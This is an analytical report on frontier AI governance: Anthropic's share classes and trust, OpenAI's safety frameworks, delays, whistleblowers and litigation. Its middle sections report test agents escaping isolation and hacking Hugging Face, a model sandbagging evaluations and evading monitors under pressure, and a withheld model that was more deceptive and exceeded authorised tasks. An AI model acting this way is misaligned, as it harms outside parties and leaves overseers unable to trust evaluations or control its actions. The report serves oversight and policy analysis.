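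The Class F share is valuable to the founders mainly because it lets them keep control while giving away most of their other shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported that each of the seven owned about 240 million Class A shares, or roughly a tenth of the company between them. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, and with ordinary shares alone they would lose votes with every donation.

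Even so, the founders have a financial stake in the company, unlike the trustees. At the closing price on 20 November, a founder's 240 million shares were worth about $21 billion, and the fifth that each plans to keep was worth about $4 billion.

Founder control is common in the industry. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures Lichtenberg cites. A body like the trust is much rarer, and it leaves Anthropic with two centres of power that could conflict.

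### If the trust and the founders disagree

If the trust's directors wanted to delay a new model and the founders wanted to release it, the board would decide by majority vote. The trust's directors would win by four to three if the trust had used its Class T share to fill its four seats and all four voted together. The founders could not use their 50.1% to replace any of the four, because the Class F share has no vote on the trust's seats.

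The same four votes could dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive. But Delaware law generally requires both the board and the shareholders to approve a merger or a change to the certificate of incorporation, so the trust's directors and the founders could each block either.

A majority of one is fragile. The trustees choose directors but do not give them orders, and a director, once elected, has a legal duty to make up their own mind. If each of the four sides with the trust with probability p, and they decide independently, the chance that the trust wins is

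P = p⁴.

The trust wins about 66% of the time if p is 90%, and about 41% of the time if p is 80%. Directors talk to each other and would probably vote together, which makes the real chance higher. But if one seat is vacant, even three directors voting together can only tie. Under the rules in force before the listing, the chief executive would then decide the matter unless he had a conflict of interest.

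The trustees could remove a director who voted against their wishes, though perhaps not before the model was released. Zinner also reports that one of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval. If someone outside the trust gives that approval, the trust can freely fill only three of the board's seven seats, which is less than a majority.

The trust's directors would also have to consider the risk of a staff revolt like the one at OpenAI. All seven of Anthropic's founders are still at the company, and many employees presumably joined because of them.

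### If the founders and the public shareholders disagree

The founders win almost every shareholder vote. Even if every holder of Class A stock voted for a proposal, the Class F share could defeat it by 50.1% to 49.9%. Anthropic warns buyers in the prospectus that they generally cannot affect the outcome of any shareholder vote, "regardless of how they vote". Issuing more Class A shares does not dilute the founders' percentage. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Dario Amodei also votes shares that belong to two charities.

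Anthropic's newer investors have lost the right they had before the listing to fill a board seat. Anthropic created that seat in 2023 so that their views would be directly represented "on the board into the future". The general vote now elects all three directors whom the trust does not choose, and the founders control that vote.

There are two exceptions. The first applies when most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, in which case its votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if the founders are split over a proposal that 60% of Class A votes support, 60% of the Class F votes also support it and the proposal passes. The public shareholders would then have decided the matter.

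The Class F share also disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. Public shareholders would then control the general vote, but they would gain power over the board slowly because the directors would divide into three groups serving three-year terms, with one group up for election each year. The Class T share has no expiry date, so the trust would still elect its four directors. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders leave.

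Until then, public shareholders can sell their shares or sue over the public benefit, though the directors would probably win. Suing requires $2 million in stock, which was about 22,500 shares at the closing price on 20 November.

Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic, but their Class N shares give them no say in who sits on the board. They can apply pressure in other ways. Rijo reported in October that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic meeting revenue targets. Zinner points out that such contracts give suppliers rights that their shares do not, but that this doesn't show anyone has used those rights to influence Anthropic. Their position still resembles Microsoft's in 2023, when Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI either.

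### If the founders and employees oppose the trust

The founders cannot overrule the trust on their own. But Mowshowitz concluded from a close reading of the October prospectus that they can with the employees' support, by combining the votes of the Class F share with those of Class E, the employees' class. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported a plan to use the employees' shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues.

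Employees could rarely use this power, since they may vote their Class E shares only on "certain limited matters". It looks like a new version of the failsafe, meant for a serious breakdown between the company and its trustees. Mowshowitz's reading is that the founders and employees would win such a dispute. The power would not help the founders win a board vote over a single model.

The older failsafe would also favour the founders if it counts all general votes together. Let t be the share of the vote needed to override the trustees. The founders supply 50.1%, so the fraction of Class A votes they need from others is

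x = (t − 0.501) / 0.499.

Anthropic gave no figure for the threshold t in 2023. If it were two-thirds, the founders would need 33% of the Class A votes, some of which are their own. At 75% they would need half, and at 85% they would need 70%. Outside investors could not reach any of these thresholds without the founders, because together they have less than half of the general vote. Before the listing, a large enough group of investors might have threatened the trust. The founders can now veto any such attempt, but this does not protect the trust from the founders themselves.

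There are arguments for letting employees help overrule the trust. Employees know the technology, and many chose Anthropic because they care about safety. A trust whose members appoint each other could go badly wrong, and somebody has to be able to correct it. A formal vote is also more orderly than a mass threat to resign.

But employees are also likely to own stock that pays out when the company grows. The trust is meant to give some influence to people without that financial interest. It would matter most when caution was about to cost a lot of money, which is also when the founders and staff would have the strongest financial reasons to override it. The best protection would be a high voting threshold and a short list of matters on which Class E can vote.

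### Does the trust have real power?

The longest-running complaint about the trust is its secrecy. More than three years after creating the trust, Anthropic had still not published the agreement that governs it. In October 2026 loops urged the company to release it, along with a separate voting agreement that might commit the trust to choosing directors in particular ways. Without these documents, outsiders could not tell how large a majority was needed to override the trustees, or how freely the trustees could make appointments.

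Anthropic's lawyers described the main provisions in 2023, and the prospectus added details, such as the rules for appointing trustees. These outlines are useful, but they cannot settle a dispute that depends on the exact wording of a clause.

The trust has also been slow to use its powers. Anthropic had planned for it to elect its first director in 2023, but Kreps joined the board only in 2024. After he left, his seat stood empty for months, as did seats on the trust itself. Anthropic designed the transfer of power to be gradual and defended this as a chance to learn, but that does not explain why the trust left empty a seat it already had the right to fill. The reason may be that qualified people without conflicts of interest are hard to find in an industry that does business with almost everyone; loops presumes that Kreps resigned because of a conflict.

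The concern that the trust is too easy to override has merit, but Anthropic has a serious answer. It called the trust an experiment, said it was not ready to recommend it to others, and noted that people rarely get something like this right on the first try. Morley and colleagues add that the failsafe protects shareholders against the trustees. An unaccountable board of five could do real damage at a company this important, through bad judgement or because somebody had won over three of its members. The weakness is that the public, for whose benefit the trust exists, has no vote on changing it and cannot sue to enforce it.

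Mowshowitz makes a different criticism, that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes the trustees as having expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". In 2023 Christiano clearly brought expertise in AI safety. The four trustees at the listing included an economist, an astrophysicist and the heads of a health charity and a security think tank, none of them known mainly for work on AI safety.

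This matters less if the trustees' main job is to pick good directors, who can then hire experts. Bernanke has managed a financial crisis, which may prepare a trustee for an emergency better than alignment research would. But the directors the trustees have picked are not AI safety specialists either. In October the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell. Narasimhan has relevant experience, because he runs a company that has to prove its products safe before selling them, but neither man could easily tell whether Anthropic's researchers had missed a danger in a model. OpenAI's equivalent committee includes Christiano and is chaired by a computer scientist.

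The trustees privately advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially those involving AI's risks. There seems to be no public case in which they delayed, changed or stopped a model. The trust contributed a closing commentary to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). Dario Amodei announced the delay to the company's next training run in November 2026, and the trustees may have pressed for it or played no part in it. By contrast, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is known to have requested two delays.

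The lack of a known case is weak evidence that the trust is powerless. Its directors can influence managers without a vote, and managers who expect an objection may drop a plan before anyone objects. But the public record would look the same if the trustees had no influence at all.

A conflict over money would be more revealing. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Anthropic can afford a pause more easily than it could before the listing, because it expects to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, more than the $70.7 billion it had promised to pay suppliers and others in the year from September 2026. But its longer-term commitments total roughly $900 billion, most of which it will have to pay from future revenue or money from new investors.

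## Rules for stopping: how a model is delayed, withheld or released

Managers, rather than boards or trustees, usually decide whether to hold back a particular model. They do so under a safety framework, a developer's published rules on which safeguards each dangerous capability requires. Twelve companies published frameworks after an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, and lawmakers increasingly build them into reporting requirements, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training runs, and OpenAI shelved a planned release. OpenAI's staff also let a dangerous test continue until its models broke into another company's systems.

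### One decision under the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which for OpenAI means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm and sets two thresholds for each:

| Capability | High threshold | Critical threshold |
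|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps a novice create a known threat | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of significant flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack |
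| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches its High threshold. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified them.

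Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that may have reached the High threshold in cybersecurity. The decision to release it goes through six steps:

1. Staff run automated tests, using a version of the model that hardly ever refuses a request, to find out the most it can do.
2. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of OpenAI leaders. The SAG decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, or asks for a deeper study, for instance by outside experts.
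3. If the model has crossed the threshold, staff list the ways it could cause severe harm, the safeguard against each, and the evidence that the safeguards work. They consider both malicious users and a misaligned model acting on its own.
4. The SAG recommends release, further testing or stronger safeguards.
5. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains.
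6. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) has no veto. Management appoints its members for one-year terms, picks its chair and can decide without it. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster", which is reasonable, since advisers should not be able to block a release by never finishing their review. But the executive under the most pressure to release a model also chooses the people who advise him on whether it is safe.

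The last step is out of date because OpenAI wrote it in April 2025, before the restructuring agreements confirmed that the SSC could halt a release itself.

Most of the process depends on whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI gives no figure for how much risk may remain or how certain the SAG must be. For this reason, ailabwatch, a blogger who follows AI companies' safety practices, wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the 2025 version was not much of a commitment, though clearly better than the previous one. Two careful people could read the same reports and disagree about whether OpenAI was following its own rules.

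OpenAI can also relax its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. It must confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions would prevent OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but a less careful rival could still lower the standard OpenAI had to meet.

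### The Frontier Governance Framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the baseline requirements of Californian and European law. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. But California can penalise a developer for breaking the framework it publishes under state law, so a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework has less legal force.

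| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Models for release, important internal agents, and some models still in development | Mainly models released to outside users |
| At the highest level of danger | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards | No explicit duty to halt |
| Outside testers | OpenAI "will" use them if it thinks a release warrants it and they are available | OpenAI "may" ask for their input |
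| Role of the SAG | Judges thresholds and safeguards | Makes recommendations |
| Harm covered | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Additional risks | | Loss of control and harmful manipulation |

Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework a watered-down version of the older one. That is fair with regard to stopping, because an AI developer can do great damage with a model it has not released, and OpenAI left most such models out of the legally enforceable document. The frameworks differ less on outside testers than they appear to, because OpenAI decides under both whether it needs them. There is also some basis for arguing that the newer framework implies a duty to stop, since OpenAI writes that it may approve continued development where the remaining risk is acceptable.

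The newer framework covers a broader range of harms, but OpenAI has been slow to report on them. The company committed to placing each new model in one of three tiers for each kind of risk. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found no such tiers in the safety reports for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it was complying with the law. It had published assessments under the Preparedness Framework, but that framework has no category for loss of control as a whole.

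### Anthropic's conditional promise

Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. OpenAI acknowledges that the reports its staff write for the SAG are similar to those in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic originally promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures were not ready for them, whatever its competitors did.

Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, in the third version of the policy. *TIME* reported that the company would now delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic also committed to publishing a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, and it separated the measures it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should adopt. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME*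 that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training while competitors went ahead.

Kaplan's argument has some merit, because a company far behind the leader would not delay dangerous AI by stopping. But Anthropic could easily avoid meeting the new condition, because its own leaders judge both the company's lead and the risk. If every developer adopted the same rule, only the leader would have to stop, and in a close race perhaps none would admit to leading. OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause, by contrast, applies only when a rival is ahead.

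OpenAI now has the stricter written rule, which requires it to halt at the Critical threshold regardless of its position relative to competitors. But neither company's conduct in 2026 followed directly from its written rules.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI models that staff were testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain has pieced together what OpenAI's staff knew and did:

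| Date | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| May | A team noticed that agents working on separate tasks were communicating, but did not understand the significance |
| 27 June | Staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to the evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 July | The agents crashed an internal server, which OpenAI repaired |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations |
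| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack, before OpenAI had realised that its own models were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its models' role |

The mistake in May is the easiest to excuse. Staff at a large AI developer see a lot of strange behaviour, and few would have guessed what this would lead to. By 27 June the responders had connected the activity to a particular test, but they still let it run. The server then crashed, which was another warning, and OpenAI restarted the evaluations three days later. It is not publicly clear who approved the restart, or whether the SAG or Altman knew about it.

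Not For Private Gain argues that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable, and quotes an OpenAI employee who said that "related incidents have been happening for a while". If so, staff may have become used to warnings that came to nothing. OpenAI was also reorganising its safety work. The *Financial Times* reported that it had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

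The Preparedness Framework did little to prevent the incident, because its main checkpoints come before a release and at the Critical threshold. The incident happened during a test, not a release, and OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical. Yet a test of dangerous capabilities can be more hazardous than a release, because staff deliberately weaken a model's safeguards to see how much it can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes from later tests that the stronger safeguards on the company's public products would have prevented the attack.

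Monitoring had a similar gap. OpenAI used other AI systems to check its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but these monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on the training and internal use of its best models, which it considered the riskiest work.

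It is still not publicly known whether anyone told the SSC about the warnings before the attack. Under the Preparedness Framework, the committee has "visibility into processes" and can demand reports from management. But OpenAI does not commit to alerting the committee to incidents in either framework, and directors cannot request a report on an incident they don't know about. The old board had the same problem in 2022, when it was not told about ChatGPT in advance.

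### What OpenAI changed

By 18 August, OpenAI had extended monitoring to all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

OpenAI also changed the rule for stopping. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system finds something concerning. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed an important security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they can establish conclusively within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Under this rule, the responders in June would have had to show that the test was safe to continue, whereas they had let it continue because they saw no need to stop it.

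A response within an hour would still leave time for damage. The models took more than 17,000 actions in their weekend-long attack on Hugging Face, or about 350 an hour if spread evenly over two days. But an hour is far better than the week OpenAI took to discover that its models were responsible.

In September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed going further by requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that a system is safe enough. The aviation and nuclear industries use safety cases, but OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet make one as rigorous as theirs, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. The proposed rule would require a decision before each run, whereas the Preparedness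 Framework mostly requires one before release.

OpenAI introduced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, on 9 November, according to its *Safety* page. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published nine days later, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. It can stop the output of models in research within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). On 27 June, staff could have stopped the test but did not think it necessary, so a faster switch would not have helped. The change to what staff must prove before continuing is probably more important than a faster switch.

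### Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August, less than three weeks after disclosing the incident, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that Astra played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls.

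OpenAI had already slowed other work because of the incident. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. On 18 August many Astra workloads were still paused, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first. It restarted the large run on 28 August, formally designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and released it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

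The evidence for the designation was strong. Astra got full marks on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. It might have encountered those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra discovered two other flaws that nobody had reported. It also found new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

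It is harder to decide whether OpenAI followed its own framework. The company had expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but did not. It also did not halt all development of Astra, and continued work that met the new controls. In its defence, the framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI described new ones in August and held back work that did not meet them. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was improvising these safeguards when it should have had standards ready.

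The objection is sound even if OpenAI complied with the letter of the rule. People who write a safety standard before a model exists do not know whether the model will pass, but those who write it afterwards know roughly what the model can do, which safeguards are ready and how much a delay would cost. They may still write a good standard, but others will find it harder to trust.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework, most of which dates to 2023. OpenAI stressed that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face incident. It had apparently not published the revision by early December, three months after releasing its first Critical model.

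OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. In a test of attempts to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. About one request in twelve still got past Astra, but OpenAI had other layers of protection and at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to break into off-limits systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did.

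However, OpenAI found that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on capability tests without detection, and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI points out that Astra did this mainly under instruction and was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. But if a future model hid its abilities unprompted, the SAG could place it below a threshold it had crossed. Under the framework, staff should assume a cautious upper limit on such a model's abilities, but this would help only if they suspected it was underperforming.

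### The shelved release

OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

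This decision is better evidence than the August pauses that OpenAI's safety staff can affect releases. Those pauses followed a public embarrassment, whereas this time the model had not caused any known accident and OpenAI gave up a planned product because of its own test results. The decision also went beyond the thresholds in the Preparedness Framework, which are based on what a model can do. The framework treats alignment as one of several possible safeguards and sets no pass mark for it, so outsiders cannot tell how badly GPT-6.1 Astra failed. They also do not know whether the SSC took part. The two delays its chair described in court in May came before this decision.

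The decision probably did OpenAI little commercial harm. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November. OpenAI reported in its launch announcement that the newer model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. OpenAI may therefore have required only that a new model be no worse than the one it replaces, which is a fairly modest standard. Withholding a model is much harder when a company has nothing else to sell, or when a rival has just released something better.

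### How much time does one company's delay buy?

On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, but continued smaller-scale research.

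Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

A simple calculation shows how most of a delay can disappear. Let d be the length of the delay, c the time the company later recovers, and g its lead over the next developer. If the company would have reached a dangerous capability first, its delay postpones that capability by

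the smaller of d − c and g.

Delaying a model does not postpone a capability that another developer would have reached first. In an invented example, a company delays a training run by 42 days but recovers 21 of them because its researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime. If the company was 12 days ahead of its nearest rival, the capability arrives only 12 days later, because the rival then reaches it first. If the company had only a one-in-three chance of holding that lead, and was otherwise behind, the average postponement is four days. The postponement would be small for any company in a close race.

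Supporters of such delays can reply that a delay should be judged by the work done during it, not by the date. Amodei wanted the time for work on security and alignment, and a safer model in March may be far better than a less safe one in February. OpenAI used its August pause to isolate its research systems and extend its monitoring. A four-day delay would do very little good by itself, but six weeks of work on a model's safeguards could do a lot if it prevents a failure like the one at Hugging Face. This argument depends on how a company uses the time, which outsiders mostly cannot see.

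A delay may also influence other companies. In September, Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI had "unilaterally slowed down in the past" and would do so again, and that competition did not justify rash decisions (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). Each company that delays makes it a little easier for its rivals to do the same, but a rival could also use the time to catch up. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's pause in August led to Anthropic's in November.

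Altman also told the council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, and that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it will stay under human control. This standard is stricter than OpenAI's framework, which lets him or someone he designates accept the remaining risk. A company that took his words literally would probably have to stop for much longer than six weeks, and could fall behind its competitors.

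The companies and their critics therefore tend to favour a joint slowdown. In the example above, if every developer delayed by 42 days and recovered 21, dangerous capabilities would arrive 21 days later, about five times the average gain from one company acting alone. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action by developers, together with government measures to monitor developers and change their incentives. OpenAI also supports common international methods for deciding when development should slow or stop, even if this slows progress in its own models' capabilities.

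A joint delay would work only if developers could check that their rivals were also waiting. Anthropic's suspended run and OpenAI's paused workloads took place inside private data centres, and other companies had to rely on what Anthropic and OpenAI told them.

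## Staff, courts, regulators and outside evaluators

A developer's directors learn about its models mostly from its managers. If the directors neglect the mission, or never hear that something has gone wrong, people outside the boardroom have to notice and act. Those who know most about the work generally have the least power to change it:

| | What they can see | What they can compel |
|---|---|---|
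| Staff | The work itself, including unreleased models | Nothing, unless many act together |
| Courts and charity supervisors | Whatever a lawsuit or investigation brings out | Testimony, documents, payments and changes in conduct |
| Regulators | Published safety documents, incident reports and records they demand | Documents and fines |
| Outside evaluators | What the developer agrees to show them | Nothing, though they can publish |

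### What staff may say

About 95% of OpenAI's staff overturned a board decision in 2023 by threatening to leave together. A single employee with a safety concern has far less leverage, and until 2024 could lose a lot of money by talking about it after leaving.

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. They could not reveal that they had made the promise, and anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused, although his shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat. *Vox* then published company documents containing the threat and his signature. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and it released most former employees from the promise.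 Anthropic had put similar terms in some severance agreements, and told former staff in July 2024 that they were free to raise safety concerns.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter asking for an anonymous way to raise concerns with directors, regulators and independent experts, and for the freedom to go public if that failed. OpenAI has since met part of this request. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (January 2026), AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, called the company's revised policy the most comprehensive of any frontier developer's.

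California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has protected employees who work on the most serious risks since January 2026. Developers may not punish them for reporting a grave danger or a breach of the act to the attorney general, federal authorities or someone inside the company who can deal with it. The largest developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and update their directors on the reports at least once a quarter.

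OpenAI's directors had no such channel in 2022 and 2023, when they depended on Altman for information. But a quarter is a long time in an emergency. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to one of their own tests, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack only 19 days later.

SB 53 also does not protect an employee who takes confidential material to a private safety group. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly doing this. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reported that they had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face attack.

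The researchers denied mishandling sensitive information. In an open letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and two advisory bodies, they wrote that the company's statements about them had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports that they accused the company of firing them for their warnings. OpenAI replied that they had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that their dismissal had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

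Outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what the researchers shared and what their contracts allowed. OpenAI may have had good grounds, since a developer cannot let each employee decide which secrets to pass on. But even if the dismissals were fair, colleagues who don't know what they may share will probably avoid even conversations that are allowed. OpenAI could address this by telling staff exactly what they may discuss with which outside groups.

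### Leaving or staying

*OpenAI Report Card* lists four safety-focused teams that OpenAI has dissolved in roughly two years: Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. OpenAI says Preparedness still exists. OpenAI had promised the Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by 2023. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Sutskever, resigned when it broke up in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

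Closing a safety team doesn't necessarily end its work, because its members may continue it elsewhere in the company. They may even have more influence on a product if they sit with its engineers. But a separate team has a leader whose job includes objecting, and outsiders can ask whether the team got the resources it was promised. Once the members are spread across the company, it is harder to establish whether anyone still has that job or whether the work gets the promised resources.

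Two resignations in 2026 attracted wide attention. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) described a surge of public concern. It also quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

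Yoshua Bengio, the founder of LawZero, advised safety-minded staff to quit in a post on 8 October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). There is a good case for his advice. Safety researchers make a developer's products more reliable and therefore easier to sell, and their presence reassures recruits and officials. People who leave can criticise the company openly, now that OpenAI no longer threatens to cancel former employees' shares if they do. They can also work for an evaluator, a regulator or a nonprofit, all of which are short of people who know how frontier models are made.

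The case for staying is that when a company's most worried staff leave, it will replace them with less worried people, who will then run the tests and decide whether strange behaviour is a reason to stop. Staying also lets employees object more than once, which resigning does not. Outside evaluators, such as those who entered OpenAI in November, also need employees to tell them what to look for.

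Whether a safety researcher should stay therefore depends on the job. A person who can stop a test, or whose findings go to the SSC, gives up real influence by leaving. One whose work mostly makes models more obedient to paying customers gives up much less. Short of leaving, staff can jointly promise to resign if the company takes a specified action, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. The same threat from safety researchers would be weaker, because they are a small minority and many of their colleagues would lose money if the company were as cautious as the researchers want.

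The effect of the resignations is hard to measure. Within weeks of Coxon's departure, Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. But the Hugging Face attack, which had become public in July, was a sufficient reason on its own for those promises.

### Musk v. Altman

Unlike staff, who can only persuade, a court can order a charity's directors to change course, but very few people can sue for such an order. California law allows a suit by the charity's directors and officers, the attorney general, people with a contractual or property interest in the charity's assets, and anyone whom the attorney general authorises to sue in the state's name. Employees and the public are not on the list, and a donor can usually sue only by showing that a gift came with conditions. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, so a court might apply different rules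 to it.

Elon Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI for unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, which means using assets given for one charitable purpose to serve something else. He also sued Microsoft for helping them.

After a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it on 18 May 2026 and dismissed his claims. The claim against Microsoft failed too, because it depended on the breach-of-trust claim (Piedmont Exedra, *The jury leaves us hanging*, 2026).

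Musk had three years to sue over the charitable trust, so OpenAI argued that he could not complain of any harm before August 2021, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. By that date OpenAI had created its for-profit arm, promised investors up to 100 times their money and accepted Microsoft's first billion dollars. The verdict implies that Musk knew enough by then to sue, or should have.

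DW reported that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, and the technology site devtake wrote that Musk planned to. An appeal would be difficult because appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for this one, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

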